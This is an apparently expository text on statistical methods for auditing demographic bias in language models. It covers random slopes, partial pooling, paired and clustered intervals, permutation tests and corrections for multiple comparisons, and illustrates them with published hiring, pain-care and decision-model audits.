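*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) gives the most recent scores, for six decision models. These are language models built to return probabilities for a fixed set of options, so that software can act on the top answer. The table shows the gaps in log odds with their 95 percent intervals. Each standard deviation is the standard error, calculated from the width of the interval, times √70. The standard deviations slightly overstate how much the true gaps vary between questions because they include noise.

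| Model | Woman minus man | Standard deviation across questions | Non-binary person minus man | Standard deviation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | +0.050 (0.036 to 0.064) | 0.06 | +0.046 (0.017 to 0.075) | 0.12 |
| pplx-decider | +0.080 (0.041 to 0.120) | 0.17 | +0.210 (0.143 to 0.278) | 0.29 |
| clef-flash | +0.097 (0.055 to 0.139) | 0.18 | +0.145 (0.060 to 0.231) | 0.36 |
| granite-switch | +0.082 (0.054 to 0.109) | 0.12 | +0.126 (0.077 to 0.175) | 0.21 |
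| Kev | +0.058 (0.038 to 0.078) | 0.09 | +0.060 (0.026 to 0.093) | 0.14 |
| d1 | +0.018 (0.000 to 0.036) | 0.08 | +0.024 (−0.008 to 0.056) | 0.14 |

Swapping a man for a woman raised the mean probability of "yes" by at most 1.5 percentage points, but the gap varies a good deal from question to question. For clef-flash, a normal distribution with these values would put the gap in the man's favor on roughly three questions in ten.

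Havinga gave each question a random slope for gender but not for race or age, so only the gender intervals account for gaps that vary between questions. The age coefficient for pplx-decider is −0.008 per decade, with an interval from −0.011 to −0.005. That width implies an error of about 0.4 log odds in a single answer. With random intercepts only, an error of that size would give the non-binary gap a standard error of about 0.01. The published interval for that gap implies 0.034, roughly three times as much. The intervals for age and race therefore hold for these 70 questions but are probably too narrow for decisions in general.

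Some older general-purpose models have much larger scores. On Llama 3.1 70B, Yang and colleagues found +1.00 for Black people, +0.70 for non-binary people and −0.72 for 100-year-olds. None of their 14 comparisons with the reference person showed a significantly larger change in the answers than a paraphrase of similar length produced. But their tests ignored the direction of the changes, so the average gaps could still be real.

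Scores from different models are also hard to compare, because when a model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the log odds can shift by a whole unit with almost no change in probability.

### Flaws in the questions

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found serious problems in the data set and dropped five of the 70 questions. In two of the five, "yes" is the worse outcome for the person, as when a company asks whether to suspend an account permanently. If a model favored women equally on all 70 questions, those two would show a penalty for women. The average gap would come out about 6 percent too small, and the slopes would falsely appear to vary.

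Human raters had seen only 29 of the 70 questions. *Discrimination by LLMs* cites the data set's rigorous validation as one reason for using it and reports 405 human evaluators, but 405 is the number of ratings, three for each of 135 prompts.

The wording also varies with the group, because the language model that filled in the demographic details often changed other words too. Christian and Mazor sorted the prompts into 1,890 sets that should have differed only in race, and 1,729 of them differed in something else. In one question about military recruitment, a 60-year-old white woman is described as "elderly" and a Hispanic woman of the same age as "young".

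Random slopes solve part of this problem. Accidental wording differences that favor different groups in different questions add to the variation in the slopes, which correctly widens the interval. But an error that tends to push the gap in the same direction across questions shifts the average gap, and no random effect can remove it. For example, the unfinished article "a(n)" appears in 27 percent of the prompts about men and 47 percent of the prompts about non-binary people.

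Christian and Mazor rebuilt 65 of the questions from fixed templates, with two genders and four races. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B still favored Black people, and Qwen also favored women, so wording errors can't explain every gap of this kind. Their regression used the model's answer to the same question with race and gender removed, instead of random intercepts. It had no random slopes, so its p-values don't account for gaps that vary between questions.

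### Partial pooling

A regression with random slopes also yields an estimate for each topic. It is a weighted average of the topic's own gap and the overall gap, which statisticians call partial pooling:

estimate = w × topic gap + (1 − w) × overall gap

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the topic's own gap. Suppose the gap in politics is 10 points with a standard error of 4, the overall gap is 2, and the topic gaps have a standard deviation of 3. The weight is 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36, so the estimate is

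0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 2 = 4.9 points

The reason for moving the estimate so far is that true gaps of 10 are rare in this population, more than two standard deviations above the average, whereas an error of several points is common. An observed gap of 10 is more likely to be a moderate gap with a lucky error than a true gap of 10. The weight changes with the data:

| Standard error of the topic's gap | Standard deviation between topics (τ) | Weight on the topic's own gap | Estimate for politics |
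|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.69 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.86 | 8.9 |

In the first row, all topics share one gap, as a regression with only random intercepts assumes. As τ grows, the estimates approach those from separate regressions for each topic.

If the overall gap and τ are known, the standard error of the partially pooled estimate is √(1 / (1/9 + 1/16)) = 2.4 points, compared with 4 for politics alone. The approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.2 to 9.6 instead of 2.2 to 17.8. Real intervals should be somewhat wider because the regression has to estimate both the overall gap and τ.

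The estimates are more accurate on average across topics, but less accurate for an unusual topic. If the true gap in politics is 10, repeated audits of this size would produce estimates averaging 4.9. This underestimate is a serious problem when the audit is meant to find the one topic on which a model treats people badly. The formula also assumes that the auditor had no reason to expect a different gap in politics. If the auditor had one, adding a coefficient for sensitive topics would let the estimate move toward the average for those topics rather than the average for all topics.

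Partial pooling is most helpful for reading long lists of results, where chance error tends to inflate the largest estimated gaps. Some statisticians therefore prefer it to corrections for multiple comparisons. Christian and Mazor single out a scholarship question on which GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 log odds, with a standard error of 0.29. It is one of 65 questions, so the best estimate of its gap is probably closer to the average gap across questions.

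### Fixed topics, random topics or separate regressions

Whether to treat topics as fixed or random depends mainly on how the auditor chose them and what the conclusion is about. Haq and Saldías picked gender, race, religion and politics because they wanted to know about those four topics. Fixed interaction terms suit that purpose because they estimate each topic's gap without pulling it toward the others. The fragments within each topic are a sample of sentences, none of which is of interest individually, so random intercepts make sense for them.

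Four topics would also be too few for random slopes. With normally distributed gaps and no other noise, a 95 percent interval for τ runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed standard deviation with four topics, and from 0.86 to 1.2 times with 70. With few topics, the estimate of τ can easily be zero even though the gaps vary, because a variance can't go below zero. The regression then works like one without random slopes, and its interval shrinks. Several of Havinga's mixed-effects fits estimated a variance as zero, and Havinga warns that their intervals are unreliable.

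Random slopes are the natural choice for the 70 decision questions because the aim is to learn about decisions in general. However, the larger population of decisions is hard to define. The questions are a sample of what a language model wrote when asked for such decisions, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the decisions that companies use language models to make.

Separate regressions assume the least. Each topic can have its own noise level and its own coefficients for everything else, and a failed fit in one topic doesn't affect the others. In a balanced audit, they give the same gaps as a linear regression with every interaction. But they produce noisy estimates for small topics, and a reader who scans the list will notice the most extreme ones first. A sensible compromise is to publish the raw gap for every topic with its standard error and the partially pooled estimate beside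 it.

### When a hierarchical fit goes wrong

Mixed-effects models can also fail without an obvious warning. Vohra and Ravikiran, whose audit tested names in hiring, lending and triage, used random intercepts for the application, the name and the set of four applications ranked together. They first estimated the hiring gap in rankings from 150 sets and later added 600 more. Four times the data should make an interval about half as wide, but the interval from the 600 new sets was five times wider than the first one.

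Vohra and Ravikiran traced the problem to the name term. Each name in the audit signals one race, so name and race are collinear, and the regression can attribute a difference between Black and White applicants to race or to the particular names. In the new data, it attributed the variance to the names. Estimating the race gap then meant comparing ten Black names with ten White ones, and the extra rankings hardly helped because they used the same names.

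On all 750 sets together, the same regression did not converge, meaning that the software found no stable solution. The analysis had fallen back on a simpler regression with errors clustered by set, so the three intervals came from different methods. Vohra and Ravikiran refitted all three samples with the simpler one:

| Sample | Sets | Black–White gap in rank positions | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
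| First | 150 | +0.022 (−0.090 to 0.134) | 0.224 |
| Added later | 600 | +0.005 (−0.054 to 0.064) | 0.118 |
| Combined | 750 | +0.008 (−0.044 to 0.060) | 0.104 |

The widths are now almost exactly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sets. An auditor can check this for any fit, and the check would have revealed the problem even if the software had reported success.

A wide interval can still be correct. If models responded very differently to individual names, ten names per race would be weak evidence about race, and the simpler regression would understate that uncertainty because it treats the names as fixed. In this audit the risk looks small. Vohra and Ravikiran estimate the standard deviation between names at 0.004 standard deviations of the outcome, and leaving out any one of the 40 names changed no main estimate by more than 0.02.

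## Confidence intervals: which observations count as independent

A confidence interval describes how much an estimate would vary if someone repeated the audit, so its width depends on what the repetition would change. An auditor could collect new answers to the same prompts, write new prompts, pick new names for each group, or test another model. Each change adds variation, and the interval includes only variation from the sources that the analysis treats as random.

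*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, computes its confidence intervals by resampling the test vignettes. It reports variation between runs separately, as an agreement rate, and its intervals do not cover changes in prompt wording. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, also separates two sources of error, sampling answers to fixed prompts and sampling the prompts themselves. It gives only a range for variation between training runs.

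Most audits aim to describe how a model treats people across many requests, so their intervals should at least include the uncertainty from using new prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) mentions a driving test with published questions as an exception, because only those questions matter. The equivalent in an audit would be a product that sends the model a short, fixed list of prompts.

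### Why temperature 0 removes little of the uncertainty

Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. At 0 the model always takes the most probable next word, so identical prompts should get identical answers. But Young and Matthews cite tests in which accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between runs configured to be deterministic. Gao and colleagues ran their hiring audit at temperature 0, but the gap they measured still needs a confidence interval because other job postings would have produced a different gap.

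Setting the temperature to 0 can also turn variance within prompts into variance between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example that also applies to audits. Suppose the probability of a "yes" varies between prompts and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, the variance between prompts is 1/12 and the average sampling variance within a prompt is 1/6. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every lower one becomes 0. The sampling variance disappears, but the variance between prompts rises to 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. With one answer per prompt, the total variance is therefore the same at both temperatures. With several answers per prompt, the average has a higher variance at temperature 0, because averaging repeated samples at temperature 1 would have removed most of the 1/6.

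Lowering the temperature can also change the gap between groups. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer. If a candidate has a 52 percent chance of a "yes" under one name and 48 percent under another, the gap grows from 4 points at temperature 1 to 100 points at temperature 0. If the chances are 90 and 60 percent, the gap falls from 30 points to zero. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, as Tamkin and colleagues did with Claude 2, removes the sampling noise without changing the gap, but it does not work when the model reasons at length before answering.

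### More samples or more prompts

Suppose an audit sends J prompts, each m times with each of two names. The variance of the average gap is

between-prompt variance / J + sampling variance / (J × m)

The between-prompt variance measures how much the model's true gap differs from prompt to prompt. The sampling variance measures how much the difference between one pair of answers varies because the model generates answers randomly. More samples per prompt reduce only the sampling variance's contribution to the uncertainty in the average gap, whereas more prompts reduce both contributions.

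In this invented example, the true gaps vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 40 points. The entries are standard errors in percentage points.

| Answers per name | 100 prompts, more samples of each | More prompts, one sample of each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 6,400 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

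With 100 prompts, the standard error cannot fall below 20/√100 = 2 points, however many times each prompt is sampled. If new prompts cost nothing to write, the best use of a budget would always be to sample each prompt once. When writing a prompt costs as much as c pairs of answers, the most efficient number of samples per prompt is √(c × sampling variance / between-prompt variance). In this example, c = 25 gives √(25 × 4) = 10 samples.

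Repeated sampling helps more when sampling noise is the larger of the two variances. Wang measured both for many pairs of models that answered the same questions and found that sampling noise was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging repeated answers cut the standard error of a typical difference between models from 4 points to between 1 and 2. Two versions of a prompt that differ by one name should be at least as alike as two models, so audits may gain even more from repeated samples, though the number of prompts still limits the gain.

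### What the noise floor measures

For yes-or-no outcomes, an auditor can estimate both variances from how often answers change. Suppose the model says "yes" with probability p under one name and q under another. Two independent answers, one for each name, differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two answers to the identical prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p) under one name and 2q(1 − q) under the other. The average of these, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), is the noise floor, and it equals the sampling variance of the difference between one answer under each name. Subtracting it from the rate at which answers differ between names leaves (p − q)², the squared gap on that prompt. Averaged across prompts, the excess over the floor is therefore the between-prompt variance of the gap plus the square of the overall gap.

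Young and Matthews measured these rates in two studies of pain care. In the first, four open-weight models assessed six acute-pain cases. Each case appeared with eight patient identities, covering four races and two sexes. The prompt either stated the identity or conveyed it through one of two names. In a pilot, the cases gave the patient's own pain rating, and two models repeated that number in every response, so the main versions described behavior instead, such as pacing or grimacing. The second study extended the audit to 24 configurations of 17 models and added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a clinician-written set. Both studies compared each identity with a White man on the same case.

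When the prompt stated the identity, Google's gemma3 12B changed its decision on a strong opioid in 17.9 percent of reruns of the identical prompt. It gave different decisions in 19.3 percent of comparisons between a White man and another patient on different random seeds. The excess of 0.014 corresponds to a typical gap of about √0.014 = 12 percentage points on a single case, in either direction. With six cases and five samples of each, the formula gives a standard error of

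√(0.014/6 + 0.179/30) = 0.091

or 9 points. Unlimited sampling would reduce it to about 5. These figures, calculated from the published rates, are rough because six cases give a poor estimate of the excess.

Young and Matthews reduced sampling noise by using the same seed for both patients, which tends to make answers to similar prompts agree. For gemma3, the rate of different decisions fell from 19.3 to 5.7 percent, which lowers the standard error in this calculation to about 6 points. In the second study, the rate with a shared seed was typically 89 percent of the rate with different seeds, and 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed showed no benefit, including every one with reasoning switched on. A likely reason is that once two chains of reasoning diverge, the same random numbers select different words.

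Shared seeds also make comparisons with the noise floor misleading. Gemma3's rate of 5.7 percent is far below its floor of 17.9 percent only because the reruns used different seeds. In a fair comparison, where both rates come from different seeds, changing the identity in the second study altered answers a median of only 0.5 percentage points more often than a rerun did.

### A paired interval by hand

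Gao and colleagues put a 95 percent interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points around GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12. A reader can reproduce it from their counts. Of the 24,024 résumé pairs, the 953 in which only the White name got a "yes" score +1, the 443 in which only the Black name did score −1, and the rest score 0. The average score is the gap, 0.0212, and the variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

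(953 + 443) / 24,024 − 0.0212² = 0.0577

The standard error is √(0.0577 / 24,024) = 0.00155, or 0.155 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 of these gives 1.82 to 2.43.

The interval is narrow because 94 percent of the pairs received matching answers. If the callback rate were 50 percent and the analyst treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, the standard error would be 0.46 points, three times as large. Miller gives the general relation:

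paired SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages and r is the correlation between the paired scores. An auditor who publishes the correlation lets readers compute the right interval from the group averages.

Haq and Saldías do not give the correlation or the number of fragments that Gemma refused for one identity and not the other, but their counts limit what that number can be. Gemma refused 182 more fragments for the stated Black identity than for the stated White one, so at least 182 fragments had different results for the two identities. At most 706 did, because only 706 fragments had different results across the six conditions. The paired standard error for the 8.3-point gap must therefore be between 0.6 and 1.2 points. Treating all responses as independent gives 1.3 points, so pairing narrows the interval, and the gap remains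 far from zero.

### Responses that share a source

The 24,024 pairs came from 6,006 postings, four from each. If a result favoring the White name in one pair tends to recur in the posting's other pairs, the four pairs carry less information than four pairs from different postings would. Gao and colleagues allowed for this with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole postings with all their pairs. The published interval comes from this bootstrap and matches the hand calculation to two decimal places, so the gaps within a posting must have been almost uncorrelated.

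Clustered standard errors use a formula to allow for correlation between scores in the same cluster. The analyst subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the results within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of scores. Within a cluster, deviations in the same direction add up and increase the standard error, while opposite ones cancel. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by 10 percent on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters as well as the number of questions.

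For clusters of equal size, clustering multiplies the variance by approximately the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is their correlation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to a safety test of Claude 2, in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a harmful response. With 328 as the sample size, the 95 percent interval for the share of prompts with a harmful response is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. Using the 1,640 responses as the sample size would be wrong, because the five responses to a prompt are not independent and the count of four refers to prompts.

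In an audit, responses to the same prompt are often strongly correlated, but the effect depends on the comparison. Haq and Saldías fitted the additive regression of the regard gap both without and with a random intercept for each fragment:

| Coefficient | 95% interval without fragment intercepts | 95% interval with fragment intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, relative to gender | −0.06 to −0.04 | −0.07 to −0.03 |
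| Race as a topic, relative to gender | 0.00 to 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Black, relative to White | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Adding fragment intercepts widens the topic intervals and narrows the group interval. According to the fitted model, differences between fragments account for 54 percent of the variance that the other terms leave unexplained, and each fragment has about 11 responses. A topic effect compares different fragments, so its standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + 10 × 0.54) = 2.5. A group effect compares responses to the same fragments, so the differences between fragments cancel. This leaves 46 percent of the variance and multiplies the standard error by √0.46 = 0.68. The regression without fragment intercepts therefore overstated the precision of the topic effects and understated that of the group effects.

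### Permutation tests and the six-case limit

A permutation test compares the observed gap with the gaps that would arise if the cue made no difference. In that case, the labels "White man" and "Black woman" on two versions of a case would be interchangeable, and swapping them would only reverse the sign of the difference. The analyst averages the differences within each case, flips the signs of these averages in every possible combination, and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The test does not assume a normal distribution.

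Six cases allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs. Even if all six differences point the same way, the observed combination and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/64 = 0.031. With five cases the minimum is 0.063, so no result could reach the usual 0.05 threshold. With ten cases the minimum is 0.002. Collecting more samples per case does not change these limits.

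In their first study, Young and Matthews initially treated each pair of responses as an independent observation. When names conveyed identity, gemma3 rated the pain of Hispanic women 0.117 points higher than that of White men, on a scale from 0 to 10. The 60 pairs gave an interval from 0.05 to 0.20 and an uncorrected p-value of 0.015. But the pairs came from only six cases, and this interval is valid for those cases. Resampling whole cases, an attempt to describe acute-pain cases in general, gave a wider interval, from 0.00 to 0.28.

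For this reason, their second study uses the case as the unit of analysis throughout and relies mainly on the 50 Q-Pain cases. The largest severity gap on those cases was 0.17 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, rated Black men 0.15 points higher than White men when the prompt stated their race, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

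Fifty cases allow too many combinations to list, so the software tries a random selection, which makes the p-value slightly random. With 10,000 combinations, a p-value near 0.007 has a standard error of about 0.0008. Young and Matthews saw one corrected p-value move from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim runs, although its data had not changed. They then switched to 200,000 combinations and gave each comparison its own fixed seed.

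### When there are few clusters

Clustered standard errors and cluster bootstraps need enough clusters to estimate how much clusters vary. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how often bootstrap intervals contained the correct score on two benchmarks. A 95 percent interval should do so 95 percent of the time. GSM-Symbolic generates variants of mathematics problems from templates, and SWE-bench Verified takes programming tasks from software repositories. Qiu varied the number of sources, meaning templates or repositories, while keeping the number of problems at 100 for GSM-Symbolic and 40 for SWE-bench Verified.

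| Benchmark | Templates or repositories | Intervals that contained the correct score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 100 | 98% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 20 | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2 | 53% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 0% |

If there is only one repository, every bootstrap sample contains the same tasks and the interval has no width. Ignoring the templates was even worse on GSM-Symbolic, where the ordinary interval contained the correct score only 51 percent of the time with 10 templates.

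Part of the problem is simple to correct. With six cases, a bootstrap understates the standard error of an average by a factor of √(5/6), and a normal interval uses a multiplier of 1.96 instead of the 2.57 from the t-distribution, which allows for the small sample. Correcting both makes the interval about 44 percent wider. The corrected interval still assumes that the case averages are roughly normal, and six cases are too few to confirm this, so Young and Matthews call their six-case intervals approximate.

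Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the normal approximation behind Miller's formulas is unsafe below a few hundred observations. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. Clustered standard errors did not fix the problem for small clustered data sets. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate, and a Bayesian model that represents the clusters for grouped data. This objection matters little for large audits such as Gao and colleagues', but it applies to many audits of specialized tasks, which are small because each case takes an expert hours to write.

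The most misleading confidence interval is one with zero width. In Young and Matthews' first study, Meta's llama3.2 3B gave each case one fixed severity rating, whatever the patient's identity or the seed. Every difference between identities was therefore zero, and so was the standard error. The model's ratings might still depend on identity in cases other than the six tested.

Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of problems per source. On both benchmarks, this brought the coverage of the concentrated designs to between 93 and 98 percent for scores based on the average success rate. An auditor could similarly estimate the variation between prompts from a previous audit, but the estimate may not apply to another system, since Qiu found that ρ differed considerably between systems tested on the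 same tasks.

### Names as a sample

A claim about Black and White applicants generalizes from the names in the audit to all names that signal those groups. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized researchers for similarly drawing conclusions about language as a whole from tests of a few words, an error he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Judd, Westfall and Kenny raised the same concern about social psychology in 2012, showing that experiments that ignore variation between their stimuli can produce far too many false positives.

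Young and Matthews found that when names conveyed identity, gemma3 rated all seven other identities as having slightly more pain than the White men. The White men had two names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other patients averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh. An audit that used only Greg Baker would have suggested that the model rates everyone else's pain higher than a White man's. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it may be noise, but the choice of one reference name could clearly have produced the pattern.

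If the true averages for names within a group have a standard deviation of s, then using K names per group adds 2s²/K to the variance of the estimated gap between two groups. Extra prompts and samples do not reduce this term. With s = 1 point, the standard error cannot fall below 1 point with two names per group, or 0.45 points with ten.

The number of names also limits how small a p-value can be. Consider a permutation test that shuffles the group labels among the names. Two names per group allow only 6 arrangements, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/6 = 0.33. Three names per group allow 20 arrangements and a minimum of 0.10, and four allow 70 and a minimum of 0.029. With fewer than four names per group, this test therefore cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, however many responses the audit collects.

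The 50 Q-Pain cases are less independent than they look because they share names. Young and Matthews used ten names per identity, and each comparison reused the same ten pairs of names across five medical contexts. If a model reacts to particular names, the five cases that share a pair will have correlated gaps. Resampling the ten pairs would be a useful check on the intervals from the name condition.

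The interval from 1.82 to 2.43 for GPT-3.5-turbo also treats the names as fixed, because the bootstrap resamples postings but uses the same lists of names each time. Suppose there were 20 names per race and the true callback rates within each race had a standard deviation of 1 point. The names would contribute a standard error of 0.32 points, compared with 0.155 from the postings, and the combined interval would run from 1.4 to 2.8. It would still show GPT-3.5-turbo favoring White names, but it would be more than twice as wide.

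### From one model to the next

None of these intervals predicts the gap in another model. In Gao and colleagues' audit, all 13 models from 2024 onward had estimates in favor of Black names. Four of these gaps were compatible with zero, and the other nine, ranging from 0.37 to 3.01 points, were significant before correction for the number of models. OpenAI's models went from a gap of 2.12 points in favor of White names in GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.61 in favor of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and then to 0.14 in the same direction, compatible with zero, in GPT-5.4-mini. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B four months apart, but their gaps were 3.01 and 0.16 points. These differences are several times the width of the interval for GPT-3.5-turbo.

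Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations and suggest that changes in alignment training caused it. However, only one of their models is from the earlier generation. The later generation has 13 models, with estimates all in the same direction. If the estimates were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all 13 would agree would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002. They are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same postings, profiles and lists of names, and many were probably trained on similar data. If the Black names on those lists happened to suggest something else that employers like, that could shift every model's estimate in the same direction.

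In a similar count, Young and Matthews found that the average severity rating was higher for Black than for White patients in 15 of 17 configurations when the prompt stated the patient's race. They treat this as a description, not as 15 separate confirmations, because the comparisons share reference responses and the models may share training data.

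## Correcting for many comparisons

When no gap exists, a test at the 5 percent level still comes out significant about one time in 20. An audit may run a test for every combination of group, topic, model, outcome and cue, so false positives accumulate quickly. Comparing three groups with a reference group, on four topics and in three models, takes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 tests. If all the true gaps are zero and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

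1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84

and the expected number is 1.8. A second outcome and a second cue would bring the total to 144 tests, with about 7 expected false positives.

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) ran an even larger audit in *Talent or Luck?*. They asked three models to explain why invented people had succeeded or failed, choosing from effort, ability, task difficulty and luck. For prompts about one person, the audit covers men and women from 15 nationalities, 6 racial groups and 6 religions, or 54 identities. With two outcomes and three models, that makes 324 tests, so about 16 would be significant at the 5% level even if every true value were zero.

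Each star in the charts comes from a test that compares one group's score with zero, the point at which the model favors internal causes (effort and ability) and external ones equally. A star therefore shows that the model prefers one kind of explanation for that group, but not that it treats the group differently from any other.

### Three corrections for the same ten p-values

A correction applies to a family of comparisons, the set of tests over which the analyst wants to limit errors. Bonferroni and Holm limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With m tests and a 5 percent limit, they work as follows:

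- Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/m.
- Holm sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. At the first failure it stops, and that test and all later ones fail.
- Benjamini-Hochberg also sorts the p-values, then compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/m. It finds the largest k that passes, and that test and all earlier ones are significant.

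Here are all three on ten invented p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
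| 8 | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Six results are significant without correction, five under Benjamini-Hochberg, and two under Holm or Bonferroni. Holm is a better default than Bonferroni because it gives the same protection and never yields fewer significant results. The two agree here, but a third p-value of 0.006 would have been significant under Holm but not Bonferroni.

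Under Benjamini-Hochberg, a p-value can also be significant when it is above its own threshold. If the third p-value were 0.016, it would exceed its threshold of 0.015 but remain significant because the fifth p-value meets its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee for its five results, which is that over many audits, on average no more than 5 percent of the significant results would be false. That average applies to the whole list, and the result with p = 0.024 is more likely to be false than the one with p = 0.001. An auditor who singles out one finding therefore can't quote 5 percent as its chance of being false.

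### When the tests share a reference group

The 84 percent figure assumes independent tests, but most audits compare several groups with the same reference. Young and Matthews compared seven patient identities with a White man. If the responses for White men happen to be low in one sample, all seven gaps rise. When the responses are independent and equally variable, any two of these gaps have a correlation of 0.5.

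Gaps measured against the same reference group often agree in sign by chance. In the first study, when names conveyed identity, two of the four models recommended strong opioids less often for all seven other identities than for White men. If the seven comparisons were independent, the probability that they would all agree in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6 percent. But because they share a reference group, all seven agree whenever White men have the highest or lowest rate of the eight identities. If identity makes no difference, the probability of that is 2 in 8, or 25 percent.

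Comparisons that share a control group are correlated, which makes Bonferroni and Holm somewhat too strict. Seven independent tests have a 30 percent chance of producing at least one false positive, but with a correlation of 0.5 the chance is about 23 percent. Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one control, accounts for this correlation and raises the threshold for each p-value from Bonferroni's 0.007 to 0.009. The gain from accounting for correlation is small here, but it grows when the outcomes also overlap, as when an audit scores the same response in three similar ways.

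Resampling can account for any pattern of correlation among the tests without a formula. The analyst shuffles the group labels among the versions of each prompt, recomputes every test statistic, and records only the largest, repeating this thousands of times. The threshold for all the tests is the value that the largest statistic exceeds in 5 percent of the shuffles. It reflects the correlation from the shared reference group and overlapping outcomes because each shuffle keeps both intact.

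Strict corrections need many shuffles when the analyst computes each p-value separately. With 10,000 random shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001. Young and Matthews corrected 1,386 tests together, and a single result would have needed a p-value below 0.00004 to pass. Their final 200,000 shuffles could produce p-values that small.

Benjamini-Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. A variant that is valid under any dependence divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For ten tests, the divisor is 2.9, and only one of the ten p-values above would remain significant, fewer than under Bonferroni. Most analysts therefore use the ordinary version, even though its guarantee may not hold for their tests.

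### Which tests belong in one family

Every correction depends on the number of tests, and deciding which tests to count requires judgment as well as statistics. The most defensible rule is to correct jointly for all the tests that could have supported the same claim.

Gao and colleagues found that Grok-4.1-fast favored Black names, with a p-value of 0.019. That result is significant for a company considering only that model, which has one race test, but not for a journalist searching all fourteen models for bias, who has to correct for fourteen tests. Gao and colleagues corrected for all fourteen, using a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/14 = 0.0036, and the race gaps for Grok and Gemini-2.5-flash were no longer significant. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, Grok's gap would have stayed significant but Gemini's would not. For gender, they give a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05/13 = 0.0038, but the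 difference doesn't affect any result.

Two other audits chose very different families of tests to correct together. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) told four small models to pretend to be, for example, a 25-year-old Black man. Each model then rated that person's mood, anger, fear and three other states in response to a headline, with or without a label marking it as true or false. They ran a separate regression for each combination of model, state and one of four kinds of headline. Each regression had coefficients for Black, Asian, female and older personas, for a total of 384. They set aside 16 as unreliable and corrected the other 368 together.

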